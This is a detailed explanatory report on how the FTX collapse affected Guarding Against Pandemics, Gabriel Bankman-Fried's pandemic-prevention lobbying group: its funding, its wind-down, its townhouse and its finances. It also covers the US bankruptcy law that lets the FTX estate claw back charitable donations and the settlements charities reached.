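# Guarding Against Pandemics after the FTX collapse: its wind-down and the recovery of donated money

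## What was Guarding Against Pandemics, and how far did it depend on FTX money?

Guarding Against Pandemics (GAP) was a non-profit lobbying group in Washington, D.C., that pressed American governments, especially Congress, to spend money on preventing the next pandemic. Gabriel Bankman-Fried ran it, and his older brother Sam, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, provided a large part of its funding. The group was a little over two years old when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. GAP's income stopped, Gabriel stepped down as director, and FTX's new managers began tracing where the company's money had gone.

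Gabriel had worked briefly as a trader at Jane Street and as a data consultant, and then took a junior post with Representative Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat. He started GAP while on Casten's staff, according to *Gabe Bankman-Fried*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a conservative-run website about advocacy groups. The *Guarding Against Pandemics* entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good, dates the founding to July 2020.

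GAP's main demand was the $30 billion that President Biden had requested for pandemic preparedness. By August 2021, congressional Democrats were considering cutting that by $25 billion, according to Common Dreams' *'Stunning': Democrats Considering Major Cuts to Future Pandemic Preparedness* (2021). Gabriel protested that having to fight for the money so soon after COVID-19 "defies belief". The request was less than one percent of a proposed $3.5 trillion spending bill, so some experts who spoke to The American Prospect thought it might pass unnoticed. But pandemic prevention had no organised supporters, and items without supporters are the first to be cut when a bill has to shrink.

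GAP set out to supply the missing pressure. Its appeal to donors, posted on the same forum in September 2021 and also titled *Guarding Against Pandemics*, argued that a modest sum spent on influencing governments might achieve a lot, because governments can put far more money into biological defence than private donors could ever raise. The post also claimed that nobody had yet tried lobbying and campaign donations systematically for this cause, and that COVID-19 had opened a political opportunity that would soon close. It conceded that there might be no useful way to measure whether lobbying works.

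The group bought advertising, starting with $150,000 worth according to InfluenceWatch, and aired some of it in the home states of Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, two Democratic senators whose votes the bill needed. It also hired lobbying firms. In 2022 it had 26 lobbyists, spent more than $1 million lobbying Congress, and owned a $3.3 million townhouse near the Capitol. The campaign for the $30 billion failed. Theodore Schleifer wrote in a 2022 Puck article, excerpted by Election Law Blog, that the bill never contained anything close to that sum and that Manchin then sank the bill.

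At the state and local level, GAP spent more than $500,000 supporting a Denver proposal to fund pandemic research through an extra 1.5 percent tax on marijuana sales. It also gave $12 million, according to Schleifer, to a California ballot measure on public health and virus detection. Its backers later postponed the California measure to 2024 because it lacked support.

### The non-profit, its PAC and the super PAC

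Three separate bodies carried out the brothers' pandemic politics, and accounts of the affair often confuse them.

GAP was a 501(c)(4), a US tax category for "social welfare" organisations, which may lobby without limit, accept donations of any size and keep their donors' names private. It also had an associated political action committee (PAC) to give money directly to candidates. Federal law capped donations to the PAC at $5,000 per person per year, so Sam could give it very little of his fortune. GAP therefore told readers of the forum that its lobbying was already well funded "by Sam Bankman-Fried and others", but that the PAC needed many small donors.

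Protect Our Future was a super PAC, a committee that may raise unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates. NBC News' *Brothers behind Democrats' 'crypto PAC' say they're actually pandemic-focused* reported that Gabriel's group vetted and endorsed candidates from both parties whom it expected to champion pandemic prevention, and that Protect Our Future, led by Democratic operatives, then designed and ran its own campaigns for some of the endorsed Democrats but none of the Republicans.

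GAP is listed as a 501(c)(4) in Washington by Siviq, a website that republishes data from Form 990, the yearly public return of US tax-exempt organisations. *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024), the report of the independent investigator in the FTX bankruptcy, wrongly defines GAP as "a political action committee". The error matters for tracing donations because a PAC must disclose its donors and GAP did not have to.

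### How FTX failed

FTX was an exchange where customers bought, sold and stored cryptocurrencies. *Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX* (Shroff and Reavis, 2024) reports that three years after its launch it was valued at $32 billion and had more than nine million customer accounts. Much of the cash that customers thought they were sending to FTX went into bank accounts belonging to Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, or to a shell company named North Dimension. There it mixed with the companies' own money, and executives drew on the combined funds for trading, start-up investments, property and donations. In early November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX could not pay them. On 11 November FTX and many of its sister companies filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11 of US law, which lets an insolvent company keep operating under court supervision, protected from individual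 creditors' lawsuits, while it works out a plan to pay them. John J. Ray III, a specialist in failed companies, replaced Bankman-Fried as chief executive, and the companies under Ray's control became known as the FTX debtors. They owed customers about $8.7 billion, according to Blockworks' *FTX debtors recover $7B, say investigation has been 'extraordinarily challenging'*. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

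### The money that came in

GAP took in $22,720,248 in 2021 and $23,704,876 in 2022, a total of $46.4 million, according to the three-year table in Grantable's *Guarding Against Pandemics*, which draws on the Form 990 filings. The same filings imply that the group had only about $360,000 in reserve at the start of 2021.

It is harder to establish how much of the $46.4 million came from FTX. The best evidence is Ray's second interim report to the FTX debtors' independent directors, *The Commingling and Misuse of Customer Deposits at FTX.com*, of June 2023. In a summary of the report that summer, the journalists Castor and Gerard wrote that $20 million reached GAP. They named GAP's PAC as the recipient, which can hardly be right because the PAC had a $5,000 limit on each donor. They named the FTX Foundation, the companies' charitable arm, as the payer, but Cleary writes of "significant donations"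 to GAP from Sam himself.

The disagreement over who paid may stem from how the foundation's grants were paid. Ray found that the foundation had no single fund of its own for grants. Its money came from various FTX and Alameda bank accounts, and often the foundation only approved a grant and had the money wired directly from one of those accounts to the recipient. Sam could therefore decide on a gift, the foundation could approve it as a grant, and Alameda could send the money.

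Ray said that the donations and purchases he listed "appear clearly to have been funded in part with commingled customer deposits". "Commingled" means that customers' deposits and company money sat in the same accounts, so no one can say which of the two any particular dollar was. His claim is therefore that the $20 million came from accounts that held customer deposits, which is weaker than saying that customers lost $20 million to GAP. The weaker claim may still be enough for a bankrupt company trying to recover what it paid out.

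Some press totals for FTX-linked money going to GAP are higher, at around $35 million, probably because they count different things. Ray's report traced selected transactions through particular bank accounts and did not attempt a full inventory. A chart of the flows, reproduced in *Issue 31* of White's newsletter, still had boxes marked "to be determined". A journalist adding up gifts from Sam and his companies would have no reason to exclude payments whose accounts had not yet been traced. Broader totals also include other recipients. InfluenceWatch reports that the brothers spent more than $70 million from 2021 until the collapse, but this covers research projects and political contributions as well as advocacy. The brothers also had a family foundation, Building a Stronger Future, which made its own grants. The figure of roughly $100 million that Blockworks took from Ray's report is for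 donations by Sam and other FTX executives, and does not show GAP's share.

Money from the mixed accounts made up about 43 percent of GAP's income over the two years on the $20 million figure, and the FTX share would be about three quarters on the $35 million figure. Cause IQ's *Guarding Against Pandemics*, a profile that also draws on tax filings, lists only two other large funders: a non-profit called Planning for Tomorrow, with $2.7 million, and the Forward Majority Fund, with $1 million. On the lower estimate, that leaves about $22.7 million with no public source. Some of it may well have been Sam's, since he was the only backer named in GAP's own appeal, but a 501(c)(4) can keep its donors private and the filings do not show whether it was.

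GAP's income in 2023 was just $25, which suggests that the true share of its funding that came from FTX money was high. Some of the fall must reflect the scandal, since few donors would have wanted to give to a group linked to the Bankman-Fried name. Still, an organisation with a broad base of supporters would normally keep a few.

### The money that went out

GAP lobbied and also made grants. Intellispect, another site that republishes tax data, lists 20 grants by GAP since 2021, worth $15,227,500 in total. GAP made 13 of them, worth $11,717,500, in 2022 and none in 2023, so the other seven, worth about $3.5 million, must date from 2021.

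| Year | Total spending | Grants to other organisations | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $11.4 million | $3.5 million | 31% |
| 2022 | $27.9 million | $11.7 million | 42% |
| Both years | $39.2 million | $15.2 million | 39% |

These shares probably understate how much GAP passed on. If Schleifer's figure of $12 million for the California ballot measure is correct, the money cannot all be among the direct grants, because the two years' grants, excluding the largest, total less than $8 million. It is more likely part of the $14.6 million of "other expenses" on the 2022 return. Adding it to the grants would raise the share that GAP passed on over the two years to nearly 70 percent. By comparison, the roughly $1 million that GAP reportedly spent on lobbying Congress in 2022 was about 4 percent of that year's spending.

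Three organizations received most of the 2022 grant money. Planning for Tomorrow received $7,550,000, FWD.us $1,605,000 and VoteVets Action Fund $1,000,000, according to Cause IQ. Campaign Legal Center Action received $750,000, NARAL Pro-Choice America and Nevada Alliance $150,000 each, and 314 Action and Emerging American Majorities $50,000 each.

These are odd recipients for a group whose tax return describes preventing another pandemic as its "one and only goal". FWD.us campaigns on immigration and criminal justice, VoteVets on behalf of progressive veterans, Campaign Legal Center Action on election law, and NARAL for abortion rights. Of the recipients named here, 314 Action, which helps scientists run for office, has perhaps the clearest connection to pandemics, and it received one of the smallest grants. GAP may have been paying these organisations for work on pandemics, or buying goodwill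 among Democrats whose votes it needed. Either way, money that began in FTX's accounts could pass through GAP to groups that had never dealt with FTX, and the estate might still pursue those groups for it.

Planning for Tomorrow further complicates the arithmetic because it gave GAP $2.7 million for general support and received $7.55 million from it, nearly two thirds of everything GAP granted in 2022. If some of the $2.7 million was GAP's own money coming back, GAP's outside income was smaller than its returns suggest, and FTX's share of that income was larger.

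## How did the organisation wind down, and what was Gabriel Bankman-Fried's part?

Gabriel Bankman-Fried resigned as GAP's director in November 2022, within days of FTX's bankruptcy filing, and the donations stopped. GAP ended 2022 with $4.3 million in cash, a townhouse and hardly any debts. But it had spent an average of $2.3 million a month that year, and at that pace the cash would have lasted less than two months.

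Keenan Lantz took over as interim executive director. GAP paid Lantz $258,000 in 2023 for working fifty hours a week, according to its tax return, which Siviq reproduces. It paid Varun Krovi, the head of federal affairs, $63,333. That is about two months' pay at the $353,333 a year Cause IQ lists for Krovi, apparently for 2022, so Krovi probably left early in 2023. The return lists Gabriel as an unpaid "former director". The board had one voting member, presumably Lantz, who signed the return as director.

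GAP reported five employees for 2023, a count that includes anyone on the payroll at any point in the year. Its spending on pay and benefits fell from about $1.6 million in 2022 to $572,000 in 2023.

The lobbying seems to have ended sooner. GAP reported no outside lobbying fees, advertising, grants or campaign activity in 2023. Because it recorded costs when a supplier did the work, not when it paid the bill, the outside lobbying firms had evidently finished by the end of 2022. GAP's tax return does not give their exact finishing dates, which would appear in the termination notices that lobbying firms file with Congress. Nor does it show whether the associated PAC closed, which would appear in the PAC's reports to the Federal Election Commission.

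By the time Lantz signed the return in November 2024, GAP's address was a private mailbox on F Street in Washington, and a Phoenix firm called The Money Wheel kept its books.

### The townhouse

GAP bought 420 3rd Street NE, on Capitol Hill, on 18 April 2022. It paid the full asking price of $3,289,000, according to the price history in Trulia's *420 3rd St NE, Washington, DC 20002*. The house is a four-bedroom Victorian-style brownstone, built in 2017, with a lift, four gas fireplaces and a temperature-controlled wine fridge. The estate agent recommended its terraces for "large-scale socializing". GAP's representatives hosted two parties at the house shortly before FTX collapsed, according to ForkLog's *House linked to Sam Bankman-Fried goes on sale for $3.28 million*.

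On 19 January 2023, GAP listed the house for sale at the price it had paid nine months earlier. The Block covered the listing in *'Dream home' near US Capitol linked to Sam Bankman-Fried*. In a court filing that month, the FTX debtors alleged that GAP had bought the house with FTX customers' money. The listing came down on 2 February. *Property Linked to FTX Customer Funds Pulled From Market*, the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a WSJ Pro Bankruptcy story, reported that the withdrawal followed the allegation.

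GAP legally owned the house, so the debtors' allegation depended on tracing the purchase price back to FTX's commingled accounts. Selling the house during the dispute would have replaced an asset that is easy to find with cash that GAP could spend.

The house went back on the market on 14 March, after less than six weeks off it, at $3,239,000. The asking price fell to $3,150,000 in April and to $3 million on 1 June. The house sold for $2.9 million on 7 July 2023, which was $389,000 less than GAP had paid, a loss of about 12 percent before agents' fees.

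GAP's accounts show no sign that it kept the proceeds. It valued the house at $3,239,185 at the end of 2022. If it had sold the house and kept the money, it would have recorded a loss of roughly $340,000 and a large increase in cash. Instead, it wrote off the entire value and ended 2023 with less than $300,000 in the bank. GAP stated on its return that the property was "transferred to escrow by the federal government pending litigation". In escrow, a third party holds an asset until the people disputing it settle or a court decides.

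The note does not mention the sale shown in Trulia's price history, which does not mention an escrow. Most likely, GAP or someone acting with its agreement sold the house on the open market, and the proceeds went into escrow. Pearson Smith Realty was the listing agent in January and at the final sale, and the last listing describes the conditions of sale as "standard". That looks more like an agreed sale than a seizure followed by a government auction.

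The return does not make clear what kind of transfer this was. GAP answered yes to a question about whether it had discovered a significant diversion of its assets, and gave its explanation there. Non-profits normally use that question to report theft or misuse, so GAP may have regarded the transfer as imposed on it rather than as a settlement it had chosen. Yet it answered no to a question about whether it had disposed of more than a quarter of its net assets, although the house made up 43 percent of them.

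It is also unclear which litigation GAP meant. It referred to the federal government, which suggests the prosecutors in Sam's criminal case rather than Ray's team, which represented private companies. In March 2024 those prosecutors asked the court to order Sam to forfeit about $11 billion, in a filing reprinted as HackerNoon's *Court Imposes $10 Billion Forfeiture Judgement on Sam Bankman Fried* (2024). In their argument, they discuss cryptocurrency accounts, a bank account, two aeroplanes and political donations, but not the house. The omission is weak evidence that they had no claim on the house, because this passage mainly covers what they had added to earlier lists of property.

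According to the filing, the court first takes away whatever interest the defendant has in a piece of property, then hears anyone else who claims a better right to it. Only afterwards can the government take final ownership. Sam's conviction would therefore not have settled who got a house that belonged to GAP. Both GAP and the estate could have contested the forfeiture at the second stage. No available account establishes whether the $2.9 million went to the government, went to FTX's creditors or stayed in escrow.

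### The accounts for 2023

GAP began 2023 with net assets of $7,568,020 and ended it with $335,091. Its income was $25 and its expenses were $7,232,954, divided as follows.

| Expense in 2023 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Write-off of the townhouse | $3,239,185 | 45% |
| Legal fees | $2,772,314 | 38% |
| Pay, payroll taxes and benefits | $571,748 | 8% |
| Other fees for services | $379,616 | 5% |
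| Information technology | $147,000 | 2% |
| Accounting | $66,500 | 1% |
| Premises, office costs, travel and meetings | $56,591 | 1% |
| Grants, outside lobbying and advertising | $0 | 0% |

Excluding the write-off, which was a loss of property rather than a payment, GAP spent almost exactly $4 million, and 69 percent of that went to lawyers. The largest legal bill came from Ballard Spahr in Philadelphia, at $958,893, according to the list of contractors on Intellispect. Lawrence & Bundy in Atlanta charged $361,898, Herrera Arellano in Phoenix $329,646 and Clayman Rosenberg Kirshner & Linder in New York $158,410. Nearly $1 million more went to lawyers who are not named in the return, because organisations have to list only their five highest-paid contractors on the form.

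GAP did not explain what all these lawyers did. It had to respond to the debtors' investigation and was in a dispute with the federal government over a townhouse, and either could have been expensive. The legal bills, which in one year came to nearly as much as the townhouse sold for, also reduced what anyone could hope to recover.

The return makes the year look more productive than it was. GAP paid for no outside lobbying and made no grants, but it reported 89 percent of its expenses as "program services", the heading for the work that a non-profit exists to do. That ratio alone could make GAP look unusually efficient. It is so high because GAP included 80 percent of its legal fees and the whole loss on the house.

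GAP listed no repayment to FTX among its 2023 expenses, and other items account for the whole fall in its cash that year. Cash fell by $4,036,866. Expenses other than the house, less the $25 of income, account for $3,993,744 of this, and small changes in deposits, prepaid costs and unpaid bills account for exactly the remaining $43,122. Unless GAP put a repayment under the wrong heading, it returned no cash to the estate in 2023. It could have repaid money in the last weeks of 2022 and recorded it under that year's large "other expenses", but nothing public suggests that it did.

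GAP also set no money aside for a claim. It reported total liabilities of $1,504 at the start of 2023 and $32 at the end. These figures do not rule out a debt to the estate, because accounting rules generally require an organisation to record a disputed claim as a liability only when it will probably have to pay and can estimate the amount.

The estate is not known to have sued GAP, and GAP is not known to have settled with either the estate or the Justice Department. Law360's *FTX Trading Ltd*, a running list of the legal news service's stories about the bankruptcy, does not mention GAP in its entries from June to September 2025. But reporters could have missed a short agreement over one house, because the bankruptcy docket had passed 15,000 numbered entries by May 2024. The escrow suggests that somebody reached an arrangement or that a court imposed one.

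After 2023, GAP had only $291,723 in cash, a $30,000 deposit and $13,400 in prepaid costs left. The cash would have covered less than a month of spending at the 2023 rate. Without new income, GAP could have paid the estate at most about $335,000 from its own funds, much less than the money from the townhouse.

Whether GAP still exists is uncertain. On its 2023 return, it answered no when asked whether it had dissolved and ceased operations. Cause IQ lists returns only for 2021, 2022 and 2023, and the tax authorities received the last of these on 15 November 2024. Siviq has no later return either. An organisation that closes is supposed to file a final return. GAP may have filed one that these sites have not picked up, or it may have stopped filing.

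### What investigators asked and found about Gabriel

Early in 2023 the FTX debtors asked the bankruptcy court for permission to subpoena Sam, four of his former executives, his parents and his brother Gabriel. The court authorised Gabriel's subpoena in February. Bankruptcy rules let a company's new managers demand documents from people who may know about its affairs before deciding whether to sue anyone, so the subpoena was not an accusation.

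White read the 110 pages of drafts and explained in *The FTX subpoenas* that most of the requests were the same for everyone. The debtors wanted records of payments from FTX and Alameda, details of personal finances, and documents about property bought for the companies' staff or for their friends and families. The request about property was broad enough to cover the townhouse. The debtors also asked Gabriel and most of the others about Sam's decision to resign and hand the companies to Ray.

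In Gabriel's case the debtors extended the requests to non-profits and similar bodies that he or Sam had founded, directed, advised or otherwise been involved with. They named nine:

- Guarding Against Pandemics
- Building a Stronger Future
- Planning for Tomorrow
- Protect Our Future
- Defending America Together
- People for Progressive Governance
- Prosperity Through Enterprise
- American Dream Institute
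- American Dream Federal Action

The debtors said the list was incomplete. They also asked for documents identifying these organisations' staff, directors and contractors and showing what each person had received. With these records, they could look for FTX money beyond its first recipient. This mattered especially for Planning for Tomorrow, which had both funded GAP and received grants from it.

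Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for the debtors, investigated the family. Its lawyers read documents from GAP and FTX, used the court's power to demand others, and drew on witness interviews and the testimony at Sam's trial. The consultants Alvarez & Marsal traced the payments. Quinn Emanuel presented the results to Cleary in March 2024, and he summarised them in his report two months later.

The investigators found that Gabriel, besides managing a non-profit that his brother supported, personally received $2.2 million traceable to FTX. This was separate from the money that went to GAP. He received $2 million as a "gift" and $200,000 under a consulting agreement of December 2021 to advise Nishad Singh, FTX's engineering director, on Singh's own charitable giving. Cleary does not describe what advice Gabriel gave.

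Quinn Emanuel also concluded that Gabriel probably knew that Sam's donations to GAP came through FTX's companies, but found no evidence that he knew the money belonged to customers. Sam's fortune came from FTX and Alameda, so someone running a group on his donations would naturally assume that the companies were the source. Until November 2022, Gabriel could have assumed this and still believed that the companies were making large profits and that Sam was free to give his share away. To know that the donations included customers' deposits, Gabriel would have needed some idea of what was happening inside the companies' bank accounts.

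The second half carries some weight because Quinn Emanuel's clients stood to gain from evidence against Gabriel, and its lawyers had GAP's own documents to search. Still, they reported finding no evidence that he knew, which is weaker than finding that he did not know. Cleary was also relaying their conclusions, not the results of his own inquiry.

When Cleary reported in May 2024, the debtors had sued both of Gabriel's parents but not him, and Quinn Emanuel was still considering "next steps" about him. Cleary reviewed the criminal cases against Sam and four other executives (Caroline Ellison, Singh, Gary Wang and Ryan Salame) and mentioned no charge against Gabriel.

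It is not publicly clear what the estate later decided about the $2.2 million. It was still bringing claims against individuals in September 2025, when Law360 reported that FTX's recovery trust had sued a former executive over money allegedly used to buy property in Maryland.

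## On what legal grounds could the estate demand gifts back, and what did charities return?

The FTX debtors could demand a donation back even from a charity that had done nothing wrong, because under US bankruptcy law such a claim depends mainly on the payer's finances and intentions at the time of the gift. The reasoning is that a company that makes a gift when it can't pay its debts is in effect giving away its creditors' money, so the creditors have a better right to it than a recipient who gave nothing in return.

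The Bankruptcy Code gives a trustee the power to undo payments, but in a Chapter 11 case the company's own managers can usually exercise it. Ray's team therefore brought the early claims. FTX's bankruptcy plan took effect on 3 January 2025, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Order on Motion to Dismiss* in one of the FTX suits. The new FTX Recovery Trust then took over the litigation.

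### Grounds for undoing a payment

Section 547 of the Code generally lets the trustee recover preferences, which are payments made shortly before a bankruptcy that favour one creditor and leave less for the rest. The company must have been insolvent when it paid, and the payment must have been made in the 90 days before filing, or within a year if the recipient was an insider, such as a director or a director's relative. For FTX, the 90 days began on 13 August 2022. A preference must also pay a debt the company already owed, which a gift normally does not do. A donation might count if FTX was paying an instalment of a legally binding pledge it had made earlier.

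The main threat to charities was section 548 of the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, on fraudulent transfers, which lets a trustee undo payments a company made in the two years before its bankruptcy filing. The trustee can show that the company paid with "actual intent to hinder, delay, or defraud" its creditors. Alternatively, without proving dishonesty, the trustee can show that the company received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return and that it was insolvent when it paid, became insolvent by paying, had too little capital for its business, or expected to run up debts it could not pay.

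A company that donates money gets little or nothing of financial value in return, so a dispute over insolvency is mostly about when the company became insolvent. White reports in *Sam Bankman-Fried's helicopter parents crash into federal court* that Sam and his parents insist his companies were solvent throughout. If a court agreed, the estate would generally have to prove intent to cheat creditors to recover the gifts.

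Section 544 lets the trustee use the rights that an ordinary creditor would have under state law. State fraudulent transfer statutes apply similar tests but usually have longer time limits. Delaware's generally reaches back four years, in this case to November 2018, before the FTX exchange opened. The extra time made little difference for most recipients. For example, the federal two-year period already covered everything GAP received in 2021 and 2022.

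Section 546 gave the debtors two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue, until 11 November 2024. A recipient could agree to extend the deadline, as recipients often do during negotiations.

### Who has to pay: an example

Undoing a payment and recovering the money are separate steps. Section 550 sets out who has to return the money: the first recipient, anyone for whose benefit the company made the payment, and any later recipients.

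Suppose an insolvent company gives $100 to a lobbying group, which then grants $40 of it to a research institute. Once the estate establishes that the $100 gift was a fraudulent transfer, it can claim $100 from the lobbying group and up to $40 from the institute, but it can recover no more than $100 in total. If the lobbying group pays in full, the institute owes nothing. If the institute pays its $40 first, the lobbying group owes at most $60.

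The estate's right to pursue both the lobbying group and the institute matters when one of them has run out of money. Suppose the lobbying group received $100, granted $40 to the institute, spent $55 on its staff and has $5 left. The estate can win a judgment for $100 against the group but collect only $5. If it also recovers the $40 from the institute, it gets $45. It cannot get the other $55 from the staff, because section 550 protects later recipients who gave value, in this case their work, in good faith and without knowing that the payment was open to challenge. An institute that received a plain grant gave nothing in return, although it might have a defence if the grant paid for specific work that the lobbying group had ordered. The organisations to which GAP passed money would have been in the institute's position.

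Now suppose that the company "lends" the $100 to one of its executives, who gives it to the lobbying group. If the loan is genuine and the executive can repay it, the company has received a right to repayment worth about $100 in exchange, so the insolvency ground fails. The estate can collect the debt from the executive, but to pursue the lobbying group it would have to show that the loan was part of a plan to cheat creditors.

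If nobody expected the executive to repay, or the executive could not, the promise to repay was worth little. The estate can then undo the payment to the executive and follow the money to the lobbying group and the institute. The lobbying group is a later recipient, so it can try the same defence as the staff, but it gave the executive nothing in return for the donation. A court might also decide that the executive never really controlled the money and only passed it on, which would make the lobbying group the first recipient, as before.

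| Whom the estate can pursue | Direct gift | Gift through a sham loan |
|---|---|---|
| Executive | Not involved | Up to $100 |
| Lobbying group | Up to $100 | Up to $100 |
| Research institute | Up to $40 | Up to $40 |
| Most it can recover in total | $100 | $100 |

### The recipients' defences

Under section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code, a recipient that acted in good faith may keep a payment only to the extent that it gave the bankrupt company value in return, which the Code defines as property or the payment or securing of a debt. A caterer who served FTX a $10,000 dinner could keep the $10,000, but a charity that accepted a $10,000 donation in good faith could have to return it, because thanks and good publicity do not count as value.

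On 8 November 2024, three days before the deadline for such suits, the debtors sued the charity Goodly Labs for $685,000. Goodly had received $500,000 in March 2022 and $185,000 that October, less than four weeks before the bankruptcy. The debtors relied on federal and Delaware fraudulent-transfer law and added a claim for unjust enrichment, a general legal remedy against someone who unfairly keeps a benefit at another's expense. They did not claim that either gift was a preference, even the October one.

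Goodly argued that the debtors could not recover the money because it came from the FTX Foundation, which was not in bankruptcy, and because nothing connected the gifts to the fraud. Chief Judge Karen Owens of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware rejected both arguments in her February 2026 *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*. According to the complaint, Sam and his colleagues controlled both the companies and the foundation, and the money left the debtors and reached Goodly on the same day. Owens found these allegations enough to treat each gift as a single transfer of the debtors' property. She also accepted that donations could have furthered the fraud because they made FTX's leaders look good, which helped to hide the theft and attract new investment. In October 2024, by contrast, the same court found that the debtors had not explained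 how buying a company furthered the scheme.

Owens did dismiss the claim for unjust enrichment, because Delaware law usually requires some wrongdoing or mistake for such a claim and the complaint alleged none by Goodly. She gave the trust 30 days to seek permission to amend it. Her ruling does not settle whether Goodly must pay, because a judge has to assume at this stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The trust would still have to prove them.

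Having spent the money is not a defence either, though it limits what the estate can collect. Churches had faced this problem for years. Trustees often demanded donations after the churches had spent them, according to Church Law & Tax's *Can Bankruptcy Courts Recover Charitable Contributions?*, and some courts had sided with the trustees because the donors had received no equivalent value, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 105-556* explains. Congress responded with an exception for charitable gifts in the U.S. Congress' *Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998* (1998). It applies only under these conditions:

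- The donor was an individual, and gave cash or a financial instrument such as shares.
- The recipient was a government body or a charity of the kind listed in section 170(c)(1) or (2) of the tax code.
- The gift was no more than 15 percent of the donor's gross income that year, or was consistent with the donor's past giving.
- The trustee is relying on insolvency and lack of fair value. The exception gives no protection if the donor intended to cheat creditors.

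The exception did little for FTX's recipients because the bankrupt donors were companies. Routing a gift through an executive would not obviously help, since the exception depends on the gift's size relative to the bankrupt party's income, and the bankrupt party was still the company.

A 501(c)(4) lobbying group such as GAP could not use the exception even if its donor were an individual who had given a modest share of their income, because it is not a charity under section 170(c)(2). Those charities are broadly the ones with 501(c)(3) status, to which donors can make tax-deductible gifts.

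### What charities paid back

The debtors' lawyers compiled a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations by the FTX companies. Sullivan & Cromwell, the debtors' main law firm, and Landis Rath & Cobb then contacted over 300 non-profits that had together received more than $200 million, as Cleary reported in May 2024. They started with the largest gifts. In each negotiation, they had to establish that the money had come from FTX. When organisations were less cooperative, the lawyers used the court's power to demand documents, and in one case they asked the judge to enforce a demand.

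By March 2024 the debtors had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without suing them. This was roughly a third of the $200 million that charities had received, and it came from roughly a sixth of the recipients. The debtors had separately recovered $10 million in April 2023 from bank accounts that the FTX Foundation still held. Even if charities had repaid the full $200 million, it would have covered only about 2 percent of the $8.7 billion that FTX owed its customers.

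The debtors concluded that pursuing the smallest gifts would probably cost more than it recovered. But they do not seem to have ruled out small recipients at the start. A member of the legal team at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that had been helping affected charities, knew of many organisations with grants under $50,000 that had received clawback letters.

Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one British and one American, that housed effective-altruism projects such as the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, made one of the largest known settlements. In late 2023 the charities announced that they had paid the estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*. If the debtors' $70 million included this payment, as seems likely from the dates, it was 38 percent of the total, and the other organisations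 paid less than $900,000 each on average.

Effective Ventures had also hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its dealings with FTX, and Mintz found no evidence that anyone at the charities had known of the fraud. The charities still returned the full amount, which is less surprising because good faith counts for little when the recipient gave nothing of value in exchange. They also had a practical reason to settle, since other donors might have stopped giving if they thought their money would go to FTX's creditors. Effective Ventures said that the settlement came entirely from FTX's original money or from donors who had agreed to that use.

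BERI, a smaller non-profit in the same movement, also returned all its FTX money through a settlement. In October 2024, shortly before the deadline for suing, FTX asked the court to approve settlements with the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Evolve Bank totaling about $21 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* (2024). Evolve was to hand over $12.77 million from FTX's own accounts, so the charity's share was about $8 million. Added to the earlier $70 million, that would bring recoveries from charities to at least $78 million. The estate does not appear to have published a later total.

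### Latona

In July 2023 the debtors sued to recover about $71 million that they said FTX and Alameda had put into the life sciences through the FTX Foundation and a Bahamian organisation, Latona Biosciences Group. The Block's *FTX administrators file to recover $71M* (2023) reported that the money went to companies including Lumen Bioscience, GreenLight Biosciences and 4J Therapeutics between February and October 2022. Do Your Own Research's *TOGETHER Files 2 extra* reported that most of it, $53.25 million, went to Platform Life Sciences. Platform ran the TOGETHER trial of COVID-19 treatments.

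The complaint called Latona a "sham non-profit", though its spending looked like pandemic philanthropy. It alleged that the purpose was Sam's "personal aggrandizement", and that he, Latona's head Ross Rheingans-Yoo and the foundation's chief executive Nicholas Beckstead also hoped to profit from the investments. CryptoSlate's *Bankrupt FTX sues Sam Bankman-Fried for $71M* quoted the statement that "for PR and political reasons it's really important to do bio things". Proof of such a motive would support the argument, which later persuaded Owens in the Goodly case, that FTX's giving helped to sustain the fraud.

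The companies had a better defence than a charity would have, because some of them had issued shares in return for the money. But the shares went to Latona, and section 548 protects a recipient only for value given to the bankrupt company. If Latona counted as the first recipient, the companies could have relied instead on section 550, under which value given to Latona might be enough. No court had to decide the point. By May 2024 the debtors had settled with every defendant except Sam. The amount they recovered does not appear in the available accounts.

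The estate's dispute with Rheingans-Yoo continued over a bonus that FTX owed him. He wanted $650,000 of it to go to 1Day Sooner, a non-profit with ties to effective altruism. The trust objected, but in January 2026 Owens ruled that it had no credible basis to do so (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-FTX Employee Can Give Bonus to Effective Altruism Group*, 2026). The trust was facing sanctions over its conduct (Sullivan, *FTX Trust Hit With Sanctions After Ch. 11 Donation Fight Loss*, 2026), and it appealed within days (Bloomberg Law, *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee's Donation of Bonus Pay*, 2026).

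### The suit against Joseph Bankman and Barbara Fried

On 18 September 2023, the debtors sued Sam's parents, Joseph Bankman and Barbara Fried, both Stanford law professors. The suit sought to recover $10 million that had originated at Alameda and a $16.4 million property in the Bahamas bought with FTX money. The debtors alleged that Bankman had broad authority in the companies, ignored signs of misconduct and helped to silence a whistleblower. They also alleged that Fried had used her influence over Sam to benefit Mind the Gap, her own political group.

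According to the complaint, Bankman directed more than $5.5 million of FTX's money to Stanford University, his employer, to win its favour. He was allegedly wary of public credit for some of the gifts, and Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying, "It seems too close to home for me."

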